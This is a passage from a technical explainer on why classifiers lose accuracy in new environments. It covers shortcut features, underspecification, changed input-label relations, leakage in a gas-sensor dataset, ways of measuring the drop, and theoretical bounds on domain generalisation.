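Marty and colleagues tested this on a variant of the coloured digits in which shape was usually the more reliable feature. They predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch from colour to shape, then trained networks on datasets of many sizes and used a shuffling test to find when they switched. In a second series they added watermarks, small patterns that identified the environment but took many samples to memorise. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. The predicted and observed switching points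 had a correlation of 0.976 across both series.

More data from the same environments can therefore stop a classifier from relying on one shortcut but lead it to rely on another. With the original coloured digits it would do neither, because colour is both simpler than shape and more accurate in training.

### Shortcuts where a simple, perfect feature exists

Simplicity bias cannot explain why a classifier uses a shortcut that is less reliable than the proper feature and no simpler. Nagarajan and colleagues studied this failure in tasks where a linear rule on the proper feature classifies everything correctly, while the shortcut is right only most of the time. They found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

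Geometric skew arises because a large group of examples is harder to separate than a small one. Suppose a shape score is positive for cows and negative for camels, and the background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Cows on grass are common, so the training set includes some that hardly look like cows, with shape scores as low as 0.1. Cows on sand are rare, and the least cow-like one scores 1. Camels follow the same pattern with the signs and backgrounds reversed.

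If training runs long enough on data that a linear rule can separate, it approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights that still give every training example a total score of at least 1 in the right direction. Using shape alone takes a weight of 10, since $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. It is much cheaper to give shape a weight of 1.82 and background a weight of 0.82:

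$$1.82 \times 0.1 + 0.82 \approx 1, \qquad 1.82 \times 1 - 0.82 = 1.$$

The classifier makes no mistakes on the training set, but it mistakes the cow with a shape score of 0.1 for a camel if that cow is on sand, because its total score becomes $0.18 - 0.82 = -0.64$. It makes the same mistake for any cow on sand with a shape score below 0.45.

Nagarajan and colleagues checked that real data have this property by showing that the weights needed to separate MNIST digits grow with the number of images. They also proved that the shortcut's weight in such tasks is between $1 - 2\sqrt{r}$ and $1/r - 1$, where $r$ is the size of the weights needed for the rare group alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. In the example $r$ is 0.1, so the bounds are 0.37 and 9. If the rare group is as hard to separate as the whole training set, $r$ is 1 and the upper bound is zero, so the classifier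 does not use the shortcut.

Statistical skew arises because training stops early. Suppose every cow has a shape score of exactly 1 and every camel −1. There is no geometric skew, and the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But if 90% of the animals are on their usual background, the first step of gradient descent adds 0.8 to the background weight for every 1 it adds to the shape weight (the 90% add 0.9, and the other 10% subtract 0.1). Later steps correct this very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the classifier improves. The ratio of the background weight to the shape weight falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so it would take about a million steps to reach half its value at 1,000 steps.

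To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a dataset in which the shortcut was right for half the images and wrong for the other half. They then copied the images where it was right until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. The copies left the geometry unchanged because they added no new images to separate, but networks trained on the larger set still depended more on the shortcut.

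Newer work suggests that shortcuts can persist after long training for reasons besides large margins. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on clustered data in which most clusters follow the shortcut. The networks learned the shortcut faster, and it could still dominate their decisions when an extra training term limited the margin.

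The scatter within each cluster turned out to matter. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, a cluster's influence on the trained network is

$$w = \frac{\pi m}{s + \pi m^2},$$

where $\pi$ is its share of the data, $m$ is the distance of its centre from the origin and $s$ is the average variance within clusters. With $m = 1$ and $s = 1$, a cluster with 90% of the data has an influence of 0.47 and one with 10% has 0.09. If $s$ is only 0.01, the two are almost equal, at 0.99 and 0.91. If this result carries over to sensors, noisy readings should make a classifier depend more on whatever pattern is most common in its training set. Lim and colleagues saw similar behaviour in larger image networks, though their proofs cover only linear ones.

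### Several classifiers with the same score

Sometimes the training data do not determine which feature the classifier should use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that score equally well on new samples from the training environment. These classifiers may behave differently in another environment, and which one the engineer gets depends on arbitrary details.

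Adding a second, identical sensor to the one-sensor example from the start shows this. The two sensors always agree in the first room, and the classifier compares the weighted sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with a threshold of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 give 97.7% accuracy in that room. In the second room, sensor 1 reads 2 units too high and sensor 2 is unaffected.

| Weight on sensor 1 | Weight on sensor 2 | First room | Second room |
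|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.7% | 51.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 75.0% |
| 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The random starting weights determine which of these classifiers gradient descent finds. The two inputs are identical in training, so every step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. The engineer cannot tell which classifier they have by testing it in the first room.

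D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training 50 copies of an image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The copies that did best on ordinary images were not reliably the best on pixelated ones.

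A similar pattern appeared in a medical system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the system differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities on all four familiar types of camera but differed markedly on the new one.

Linear models, like large networks, can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so each predictor used different representatives from the same groups of variants. All the predictors did about equally well on British test subjects. Their accuracy on non-British subjects varied far more, and their rankings in the two populations were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.135).

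Chance explains only part of these failures. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary images and 19.7% on pixelated ones, a drop of about 56 points. The drop varied by a few points among the 50 copies, so picking the best copy would recover little of the loss. However, D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative. Changing the seed produces only some of the classifiers that would fit the data, and others might do much better.

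### When the relation itself changes

In the one-sensor example, an offset of +2 reverses which class a reading of 2 indicates. A classifier whose only input is the reading must give the same answer for that reading in both rooms. Its best option is a threshold of 2, which scores 75.0% in each room. A classifier that also took the room as an input could use the right threshold for each and score 97.7%. No choice of model or training method can close this 22.7-point gap while the reading is the only input.

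Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, give general bounds for such gaps. They compare the best classifier that ignores the environment with the best one that has some information about it. The first makes more errors, and the difference in error rate is at most the probability that the two classifiers disagree. The lower bound is the same probability with each disagreement weighted by the better-informed classifier's confidence, which is the difference in probability between its two most probable classes. In the example the two classifiers disagree on 25% of readings, so the error rates differ by at most 25 percentage points. Knowing the environment therefore helps most when the same input clearly indicates different classes in different environments.

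Zhu and colleagues point out that one classifier can do well in every domain of the usual image benchmarks, because a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a painting. They suggest that this is why ERM is so hard to beat on those benchmarks.

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss an idea from Bernhard Schölkopf that the relation $P(y|x)$ often stays the same between environments when the input causes the label, and often changes when the label causes the input. In gas sensing the label causes the input, so the relation is likely to change. The Wi-Fi calculation in the previous section is another example of the relation changing.

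Whether the relation between inputs and label stays stable also depends on which inputs the classifier receives. If temperature caused the offset, adding the reading from a thermometer on the device as an input could make the relation stable again. The classifier would still have to learn how temperature affects the other readings, and it could make errors at temperatures absent from training.

### Telling the causes apart

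An engineer who has labelled samples from the new environment can test for each cause.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the training range | Score separately the new samples that resemble training samples and those that do not | Most errors are on the unfamiliar samples |
| Shortcut feature | Shuffle the suspected feature among test samples from the training environments | Accuracy falls sharply |
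| Underspecification | Retrain several times with different random seeds | Scores agree in the old environment and vary widely in the new one |
| Changed relation | Train one classifier on both environments together, and one on each separately | The separate classifiers do well and the joint one does not |

Each test has weaknesses. With 128 features, every reading can be within its usual range even though the combination is new. Shuffling shows which features a classifier uses, but the engineer also has to check whether those features still predict the label in the new environment. Copies that all fail in the same way may share a bias that changing the seed would not reveal. A joint classifier may do badly because it is too small to represent a rule that works in both environments, which the engineer can check by trying a larger one.

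The coloured digits are a useful case because the answers are known. The training data contain digits of every shape in both colours, so unfamiliar inputs do not explain the fall in accuracy. Chance does not explain it either, because the standard deviation of test accuracy over ten training runs was only 0.6 points.

The other two causes both contribute. Colour is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment, so a classifier made for that environment could reverse the colour rule and score 90%. A fixed classifier can guarantee at most 75% across all three environments, by following the shape. The changed relation therefore accounts for 15 points of the loss (90% to 75%), and the network's reliance on colour accounts for the other 58 (75% to 17.1%). *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduces a version of the task that has covariate shift but keeps the relation between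 image and label the same in every environment.

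## How should the drop be measured?

A fair measurement keeps at least one whole environment out of training and out of every decision about the model. It then compares accuracy there with accuracy on new samples from the training environments. Many studies instead split pooled data at random, which can hide the drop completely.

### Random splits and held-out environments

A random split pools the samples from every environment and sets some aside for testing. Most test samples then have close neighbours in the training set, such as readings from the same room or the same afternoon. The test set contains no new environment, so the score doesn't measure how well the classifier would do in one.

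A leave-one-environment-out test trains the classifier on all environments but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment. For sensors that age, it is more realistic to use a time-ordered test, which trains only on data collected before the test data.

In *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025), Schaller, Kruse and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the 36-month gas recordings. For the random split they used ten-fold cross-validation over all ten batches. For the time-ordered test they trained on batches 1 to 5, which end in month 16, and tested on batches 6 to 10. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a classifier's detections of a gas that are correct with the share of that gas's occurrences that it finds.

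| Model | Random split | Later batches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Drift ensemble | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The team's own automated ensemble | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The random split was also a poor basis for choosing a model. Logistic regression scored lowest on it but came third on the later batches. The drift ensemble, which earlier researchers had designed for this dataset, fell from a tie for second place to last.

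Some of the drop occurs because the time-ordered test had only 3,633 training samples, while each round of cross-validation had about 12,500. The test also covers 20 months without retraining, which is why the losses are much larger than the 13 points that Warner and colleagues' network lost when they retrained it before each new batch.

### Recognising a gas before its release

A random split is especially misleading when the label is correlated with the environment. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) report an example in *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations*. The dataset, which Vergara and colleagues published in 2013, contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel. Each recording lasts 260 seconds, and the gas enters the tunnel after 20 seconds.

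The timestamps in the file names show that the experimenters recorded the gases in separate periods, often weeks apart, and never alternated them from one recording to the next. The original description could give the impression that the order was random. Because the sensors' baseline drifted over the same months, it could indicate when a recording was made and therefore which gas was present.

To test this, Dennler and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on single moments of the recordings, using a random 80% of the data for training and the other 20% for testing. The classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second, almost 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. Guessing would score 10%. Accuracy was 100% from 40 seconds on, when the gas had presumably reached the sensors. A researcher who looked only at the 100% figure would have taken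 it as evidence of excellent gas recognition.

The usual correction is to subtract each sensor's initial reading from the rest of the recording. Every recording then starts at zero, so accuracy at the start fell to chance. But accuracy was clearly above chance again after 5 seconds, when there was still no gas, and reached about 80% at 35 seconds. Some gas may have arrived by 35 seconds, so the result at 5 seconds is more reliable evidence. The baseline also drifts within a recording, and this drift differed between periods. Dennler and colleagues suspect that the sensors were still recovering from earlier gas.

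They then looked for a part of the data with less drift. They kept methanol, ethylene and butanol, which the experimenters had recorded close together in time, dropped the sensor that drifted most, and switched to a sensor board off to the side of the gas stream. On the raw signal, accuracy was about 75% before the gas arrived and hardly changed afterwards, so the gas contributed almost nothing. After baseline subtraction, accuracy was only slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing until the release, then rose to just over 60%, as it should in a sound experiment. That is far below 100%, though it may understate what the sensors can do, because a board off to the side gets less gas.

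Dennler and colleagues found 18 publications that had used the dataset for gas classification without guarding against this problem. At least one reported 100% accuracy. It is unknown how much each result was overstated, because the publications used different parts of the data and few came with code.

Holding out a period would not repair such a dataset, because if a gas occurs in only one period, removing that period from the training set removes the gas as well. The problem has to be fixed during data collection. Dennler and colleagues recommend presenting gases in a shuffled order, or at least recording every gas in several separate periods and splitting by period. They also recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals. Their check for leakage is easy to copy, since it only requires testing the classifier on readings from before the event it is meant to detect. If the classifier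 beats guessing on those readings, the test is leaking.

### Harder rooms and failures to transfer

For example, an engineer has equal amounts of data from 20 rooms, and a classifier scores 96% on a random split. When the engineer holds out four of the rooms, one at a time, it scores 91%, 84%, 78% and 47% in them. The mean is 75%, which is 21 points below the random-split score, but the worst room is 49 points below it. Even if the test is clean, these scores don't show why accuracy fell.

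The engineer now records a large training set in the worst room, trains a second model on that room alone, and tests it on new samples from there. It scores 70%. So of the 49 points lost, 26 (96 to 70) reflect a harder environment and 23 (70 to 47) reflect a failure to transfer. Better training on the other rooms could be expected to recover at most those 23 points. The rest may need a better sensor. This estimate depends on the second model being a good one. If a better model reached 80% in that room, ten of the 26 points would count as failure to transfer instead.

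In the one-sensor example, the whole drop is a failure to transfer, because a new threshold restores the original accuracy.

The choice of baseline therefore matters. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, describes measuring the drop as "crucial but subtle". It uses different in-distribution comparisons for different datasets because the ideal comparison is often impractical.

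Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found signs of both parts of the drop in photographs. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small images in ten classes, and other researchers later built new test sets for it by nearly the same procedure. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 did worse on the new sets than on the original. Networks trained only on ImageNet, a different collection, lost less accuracy but still lost some. Training on ImageNet should favour neither the original test set nor the new ones, so the remaining loss suggests that the new images are harder for current networks, although people do about equally well on both.

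*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) attributes much of the accuracy drop on image datasets to a larger share of confusing images. However, it measures confusion using a model's own class probabilities, so an image can count as difficult because the model has learned a shortcut.

### Splitting the drop by type of shift

A more formal method, in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), divides the drop according to what changed. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the new one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss on input $x$ in each. The two losses can be compared only on inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$, with density

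$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is high where both densities are high and zero where either is zero. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The first term is large if the new environment has more of the inputs that were already difficult in training. The second measures how the relation between input and label changes, and the third covers inputs that are rare or absent in training.

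For example, suppose a sensor's inputs fall into three groups by air temperature.

| Air | Share in training | Share in new room | Error in training | Error in new room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 80% | 0% | 2% | none recorded |
| Warm | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Hot | 0% | 50% | none recorded | 40% |

The error rate rises from 3.6% to 30%. Only warm air occurs in both rooms, so $S$ contains only warm inputs. Of this 26.4-point rise, 6.4 points come from having more warm air (3.6 to 10), 10 from the changed relation in warm air (10 to 20) and 10 from hot air (20 to 30).

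Real inputs rarely fall into such neat groups, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which environment an input came from, using equal numbers of samples from both. Each training sample is weighted by its estimated probability of coming from the new environment, and each new sample by its estimated probability of coming from the old one. The weighted average loss on the training samples estimates $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]$, and the weighted average loss on the new samples estimates $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$. This requires labels from the new environment, but fewer than training a new model would.

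The method was useful on census data. A model that predicted employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had left education out of its inputs, and the decomposition attributed much of the loss to the middle term. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under, and the loss was mostly in the last term. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young people, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

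These terms don't replace the comparison with a model trained in the new room, because the middle term includes both relations that have become noisier and relations that have merely moved, and retraining can fix only those that moved. The method also needs the data from the two rooms to overlap. Wi-Fi signals depend so strongly on the room that the second classifier might separate two rooms perfectly, leaving almost nothing to compare. Cai and colleagues allow for this by letting the user apply the decomposition to a few chosen features instead of the full input.

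### Choosing a model without the test environment

Training a classifier involves choices such as the size of the network and when to stop. Engineers usually try several settings and keep the one that scores best on validation data. In domain generalisation it is unclear where the validation data should come from, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method without a rule for this is incomplete. The paper's testbed, DomainBed, includes three such rules: the validation data can be samples set aside from the training environments, a whole training environment that is held out, or data from the test environment.

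The last rule breaks the terms of the problem and also inflates the score. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 75% in the new environment, and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will score about 80.6% on average, which is 5.6 points above its true accuracy.

Validating on the training environments uses no data from the test environment, but it can favour models that rely on shortcuts. On the coloured digits it would select the network that relied on colour, although the one trained on greyscale images did far better in the test environment. Holding out one training environment for validation would not help there, since colour predicts the label better than shape in both of them. It helps only if the shortcut fails in at least one training environment. It also leaves less data for training. With four environments, one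 is for the final test and one for validation, which leaves two for training.

The choice of selection rule can change how methods compare. Accuracy also differs between selection rules in the HAROOD benchmark, which covers body-worn sensors. A published accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

### How many environments are enough

Random seeds add another source of error, as the experiments on underspecification showed. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares methods on wildlife photographs from four camera-trap locations. The published average for ERM is 53.0%, but the paper's own rerun gave 48.6%. At one location the rerun scored 40.8% (±5.8 points), against a published 49.3%. The gap between the two ERM averages is larger than the spread among the published averages of eleven other methods, which ranged from 50.5% to 54.4%. The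 setup may have differed as well as the seeds, but either way a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that a method is better.

Repeating the training with more seeds reduces this error, but it doesn't address the small number of environments, which is usually the larger problem. In the example with four held-out rooms and 1,000 test samples in each, treating all 4,000 samples as independent gives the mean accuracy of 75% a margin of error of about 1.3 points. That margin applies only to new samples from the same four rooms. The owner of a fifth room needs to know how much accuracy varies between rooms, and there are only four rooms to estimate that from. Their accuracies have a standard deviation of 19.4 points, so the usual 95% interval for the mean runs from 44% to beyond 100%.

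The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between methods. If two methods are equally good, one of them will still win in all four rooms one time in eight. The probability that one method wins in every room falls below 5% only with at least six rooms (it is 3.1% with six). Many of the studies of real sensors have fewer than six.

Miller and colleagues saw a related effect when they simulated test sets full of near-duplicates by making several altered versions of each of a small number of CIFAR-10 images. Models' out-of-distribution scores then scattered much more widely, and duplicates in the test set contributed more to this than duplicates in the training set. Thousands of readings from one room are also near-duplicates.

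### Accuracy on the line

If models with higher in-distribution accuracy are also more accurate in new environments, an engineer can choose between them by in-distribution accuracy, even without data from a new environment. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from logistic regression and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its in-distribution accuracy, and for many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models between CIFAR-10 and one of its rebuilt versions, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Training for longer, adding data from the same source or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

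The line is straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues replaced each accuracy $a$ by $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. They also proved that such a line appears in a simple model with two normally distributed classes. If the distance between the class means shrinks by a factor $\alpha$, the spread grows by a factor $\gamma$ and the means also move in a random direction, then

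$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}).$$

When $\alpha/\gamma = 0.5$, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy in its home environment scores 69.1% in the new one, and a classifier with 97.7% scores 84.1%. The drops are similar, at 15.0 and 13.6 points, and the classifier that was more accurate at home is still more accurate in the new environment.

This may not carry over to small sensor arrays, because the possible deviation from the line shrinks with the square root of the number of input features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the gas array has 128, so by this formula the gas classifiers could deviate from the line about five times as far. Sensor drift also may not be random in direction. With a single sensor, any offset acts directly on the classifier's only feature.

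Schaller and colleagues compared random-split and later-batch scores for only six models. The best model on the random split was also best on the later batches, but the other five show no visible relation between the two scores. Their random-split scores are too close together (0.95 to 0.98) to support a firm conclusion.

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions among images too. One was Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue slides and are tested on slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Another was CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the images, where the line explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as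 the images.

The models that are most accurate in the training environment can even be the least accurate elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. A plausible mechanism is that a model can fit wrongly labelled examples only by giving weight to irrelevant features, which lowers accuracy slightly in the training environment and much more where those features behave differently.

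### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

Some researchers took accuracy on the line as evidence that shortcuts are rare in practice, because a model that relied on one should gain accuracy in its training environment and lose it in a new one. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests are flawed. A test can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in the test environment badly enough to hurt accuracy. They derived conditions for this and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line, so in their view these datasets are badly specified for testing robustness to shortcuts.

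Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of patients with the condition showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it after diagnosis. If the test hospital's X-rays also show the tubes, a model that detects tubes will do well there but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

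In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures inside existing test sets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test samples each one got right. They then used an optimiser to search for the subset of samples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. On chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the full test set, but −0.60 on a subset with about three quarters of the images. The overall score can improve even if accuracy falls by one point on three quarters of a test set, provided it rises by more than three points on the rest, so the average can hide a loss for most patients.

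A search for subsets with a negative correlation is likely to find some, so the paper includes several checks. The researchers chose each subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified samples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. With a correlation cut-off of −0.3, the largest subset held about half of a set of online comments but only 6% of a set of sketches. The original reading of accuracy on the line therefore seems mostly right for at least some datasets.

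The critics advise preferring benchmarks on which models' in-distribution accuracy does not predict their out-of-distribution accuracy. Such benchmarks are useful for testing whether a method resists shortcuts, but not for estimating how often shortcuts matter, because the answer depends on which benchmarks were chosen. Selection also affects the size of published drops, since WILDS includes only datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy. An engineer working on a particular device learns more by holding out a few of that device's environments and looking at each score separately.

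### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate accuracy in a new environment from unlabelled inputs. Some use the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class. One of these sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar samples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If the model is 97.7% accurate, for example, 97.7% of familiar samples lie above the threshold. The share of new samples above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy. Other methods train several models and measure how often they agree, and still others compute a distance between the old and new data.

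In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset they calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the models, and counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. Nine of the ten were effective on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions such as blur or noise. Most methods did much worse on natural shifts. Only four were effective on one of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, where the correlation was 0.85 for model agreement and 0.42 for the change in average confidence. One exception among the natural shifts was a dataset of objects against new backgrounds, on which nine methods were effective. Yu and colleagues suggest that new backgrounds mainly change the inputs and leave the relation between input and label unchanged.

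A high rank correlation helps an engineer choose between models, but it doesn't give the size of the drop. Predictions that are 20 points too high for every model would still rank them perfectly.

The one-sensor example shows how badly an estimate can fail when the relation changes. With an offset of +2, the readings for A centre on 2, where the classifier is almost certain of B. Few readings fall near the threshold of 1, even fewer than in the first room, so the confidence method would predict an accuracy of about 99%, but the true accuracy is 51.1%. Agreement would do no better, because every copy has learned a threshold near 1 and they all make the same mistakes.

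A distance would at least give a warning here, because the classifier labels about 99% of the samples B, compared with half in the first room. But it would also label about 99% of the samples B in a room with no offset where nearly every sample really was B, and its accuracy there would be about 98%. Distances can also raise false alarms, because a large change in a feature that the classifier ignores doesn't reduce accuracy. Miller and colleagues note that the standard theoretical bounds, which limit the drop by a distance between the two distributions, are too loose to predict a model's accuracy on the new distribution.

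These methods are more useful for deciding when to collect labels than for replacing them. A random sample of 100 labelled readings from the new room estimates accuracy there to within about 10 points, whatever the kind of shift.

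## Can any method guarantee accuracy in an environment it has not seen?

No method can guarantee accuracy in an unseen environment from training data alone. Suppose a gas alarm has two sensors, each of which reports either "gas" or "no gas", and gas is present half the time. In every training room the sensors agree and are right. In a new room they always disagree. Either sensor could be the one that still works there, and the readings would look the same in both cases. Any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so a classifier's accuracies in the two cases add up to 100%. No classifier can therefore guarantee more than 50%, which is the accuracy of a coin toss. More data from the training rooms would not help, because the sensors always agree there.

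Every guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that links the new environment to the old ones. Arjovsky says this assumption should be roughly true in real problems and strong enough for an algorithm to benefit from it.

### A bound for two environments

The best-known guarantee assumes that the two environments have similar inputs and that one classifier can do well in both. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier $h$ in a chosen class satisfies

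$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

$R_S(h)$ is its error rate in the training environment $S$ and $R_T(h)$ its error rate in the new environment $T$. (With a finite sample, the bound also needs a term for sampling error.)

The divergence $d(S,T)$ compares the inputs in the two environments. Two classifiers from the class may disagree more often in one environment than in the other, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between these two disagreement rates over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error, $R_S + R_T$, that any single classifier in the class can reach.

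To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches $\lambda$. In the new environment, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ higher than in training, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

In the one-sensor example, the class contains every rule that labels a reading B when it is above some threshold. Two such rules give different labels only to readings between their thresholds, so half the divergence is the largest difference between the two environments in how often readings fall in any one interval.

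| Offset in new room | Training error | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound on new error | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 2.3% | 7.9% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| +1 | 2.3% | 34.2% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 25.0% |
| +2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 102.3% | 48.9% |

The bound on the error rate is loose but still informative for the smallest offset. With an offset of +1 it is higher than the error rate of guessing, and with +2 it exceeds 100%.

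An engineer needs only unlabelled readings from the new room to calculate the divergence, but also needs their labels to calculate $\lambda$. If the new room had the same inputs with every label reversed, the divergence would be zero and $\lambda$ would be 1. Before installation, the engineer has no data from the room and can calculate neither term.

### Environments as random draws

Another approach is to assume that the training environments and the new one are independent random draws from the same population, such as all the kitchens in a city. We can then make statistical inferences about unseen kitchens just as we do about unseen samples.

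The simplest case is a classifier that the engineer finalises before testing. If it fails in more than 5% of rooms, the probability that it passes in 59 randomly chosen rooms is below $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. Passing in all 59 is therefore good evidence that it fails in at most 5% of rooms. Passing in all of ten rooms would be equally good evidence only that it fails in at most 26%, however many samples the engineer took in each.

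Training makes this harder because it picks the classifier that did best in those same rooms. If it picks from 1,000 candidates, the chance that some bad candidate passes in all of those rooms is up to 1,000 times larger, so the engineer needs 194 rooms instead of 59.

Most classes contain infinitely many candidates, so theorists replace the count with a measure of flexibility. In ordinary learning this is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) introduced an equivalent for environments, the domain shattering dimension, which is the largest number of environments for which the class contains a classifier for every pattern of success and failure. A classifier succeeds in an environment if its error is below $\tau-\alpha$ and fails if its error is above $\tau$,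 where $\tau$ is the highest acceptable error and $\alpha$ is a margin.

For the one-sensor example, the dimension is at most 2, however many rooms there are. A threshold that works in a room with a small offset and in a room with a large offset also works in any room with an offset between those two. With three rooms, the pattern in which a threshold works at the smallest and largest offsets but fails at the middle one is therefore impossible.

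Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that some classifier in the class has an error comfortably below $\tau$ in every environment, and nothing else about how the environments are related. Their algorithm picks the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training environment. With $n$ environments and a dimension of $d$, the share of new environments where its error exceeds $\tau$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

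$$\frac{d\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general, though this proof applies to a slightly stricter error threshold and a slightly larger family of environments.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) can fail in a new environment because it minimises average error. Suppose one classifier has an error of 30% in every environment, and another has 0% in half of them and 50% in the rest. ERM selects the second, whose average error is 25%, even though on a two-class task it would do no better than chance in half of all new environments.

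The domain shattering dimension is at most proportional to the VC dimension times $\log(1/\alpha)$, so any class that can be learned from samples in one environment can also be learned from enough environments. However, an engineer cannot use the theorem to calculate how many environments to collect data from, because the constant is unspecified and the dimension is generally hard to compute. If the environments fall into a few types, and every classifier in the class has nearly the same error in all environments of a type, the dimension is at most the number of types.

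### How many environments invariance methods need

Invariance methods look for features that have the same relation to the label in every training environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments this takes in a simple model. Each example has invariant features, whose distribution given the label never changes, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose class means vary between environments. All the features are normally distributed, the classifier's input is a linear mixture of them, and there are unlimited training samples from each environment.

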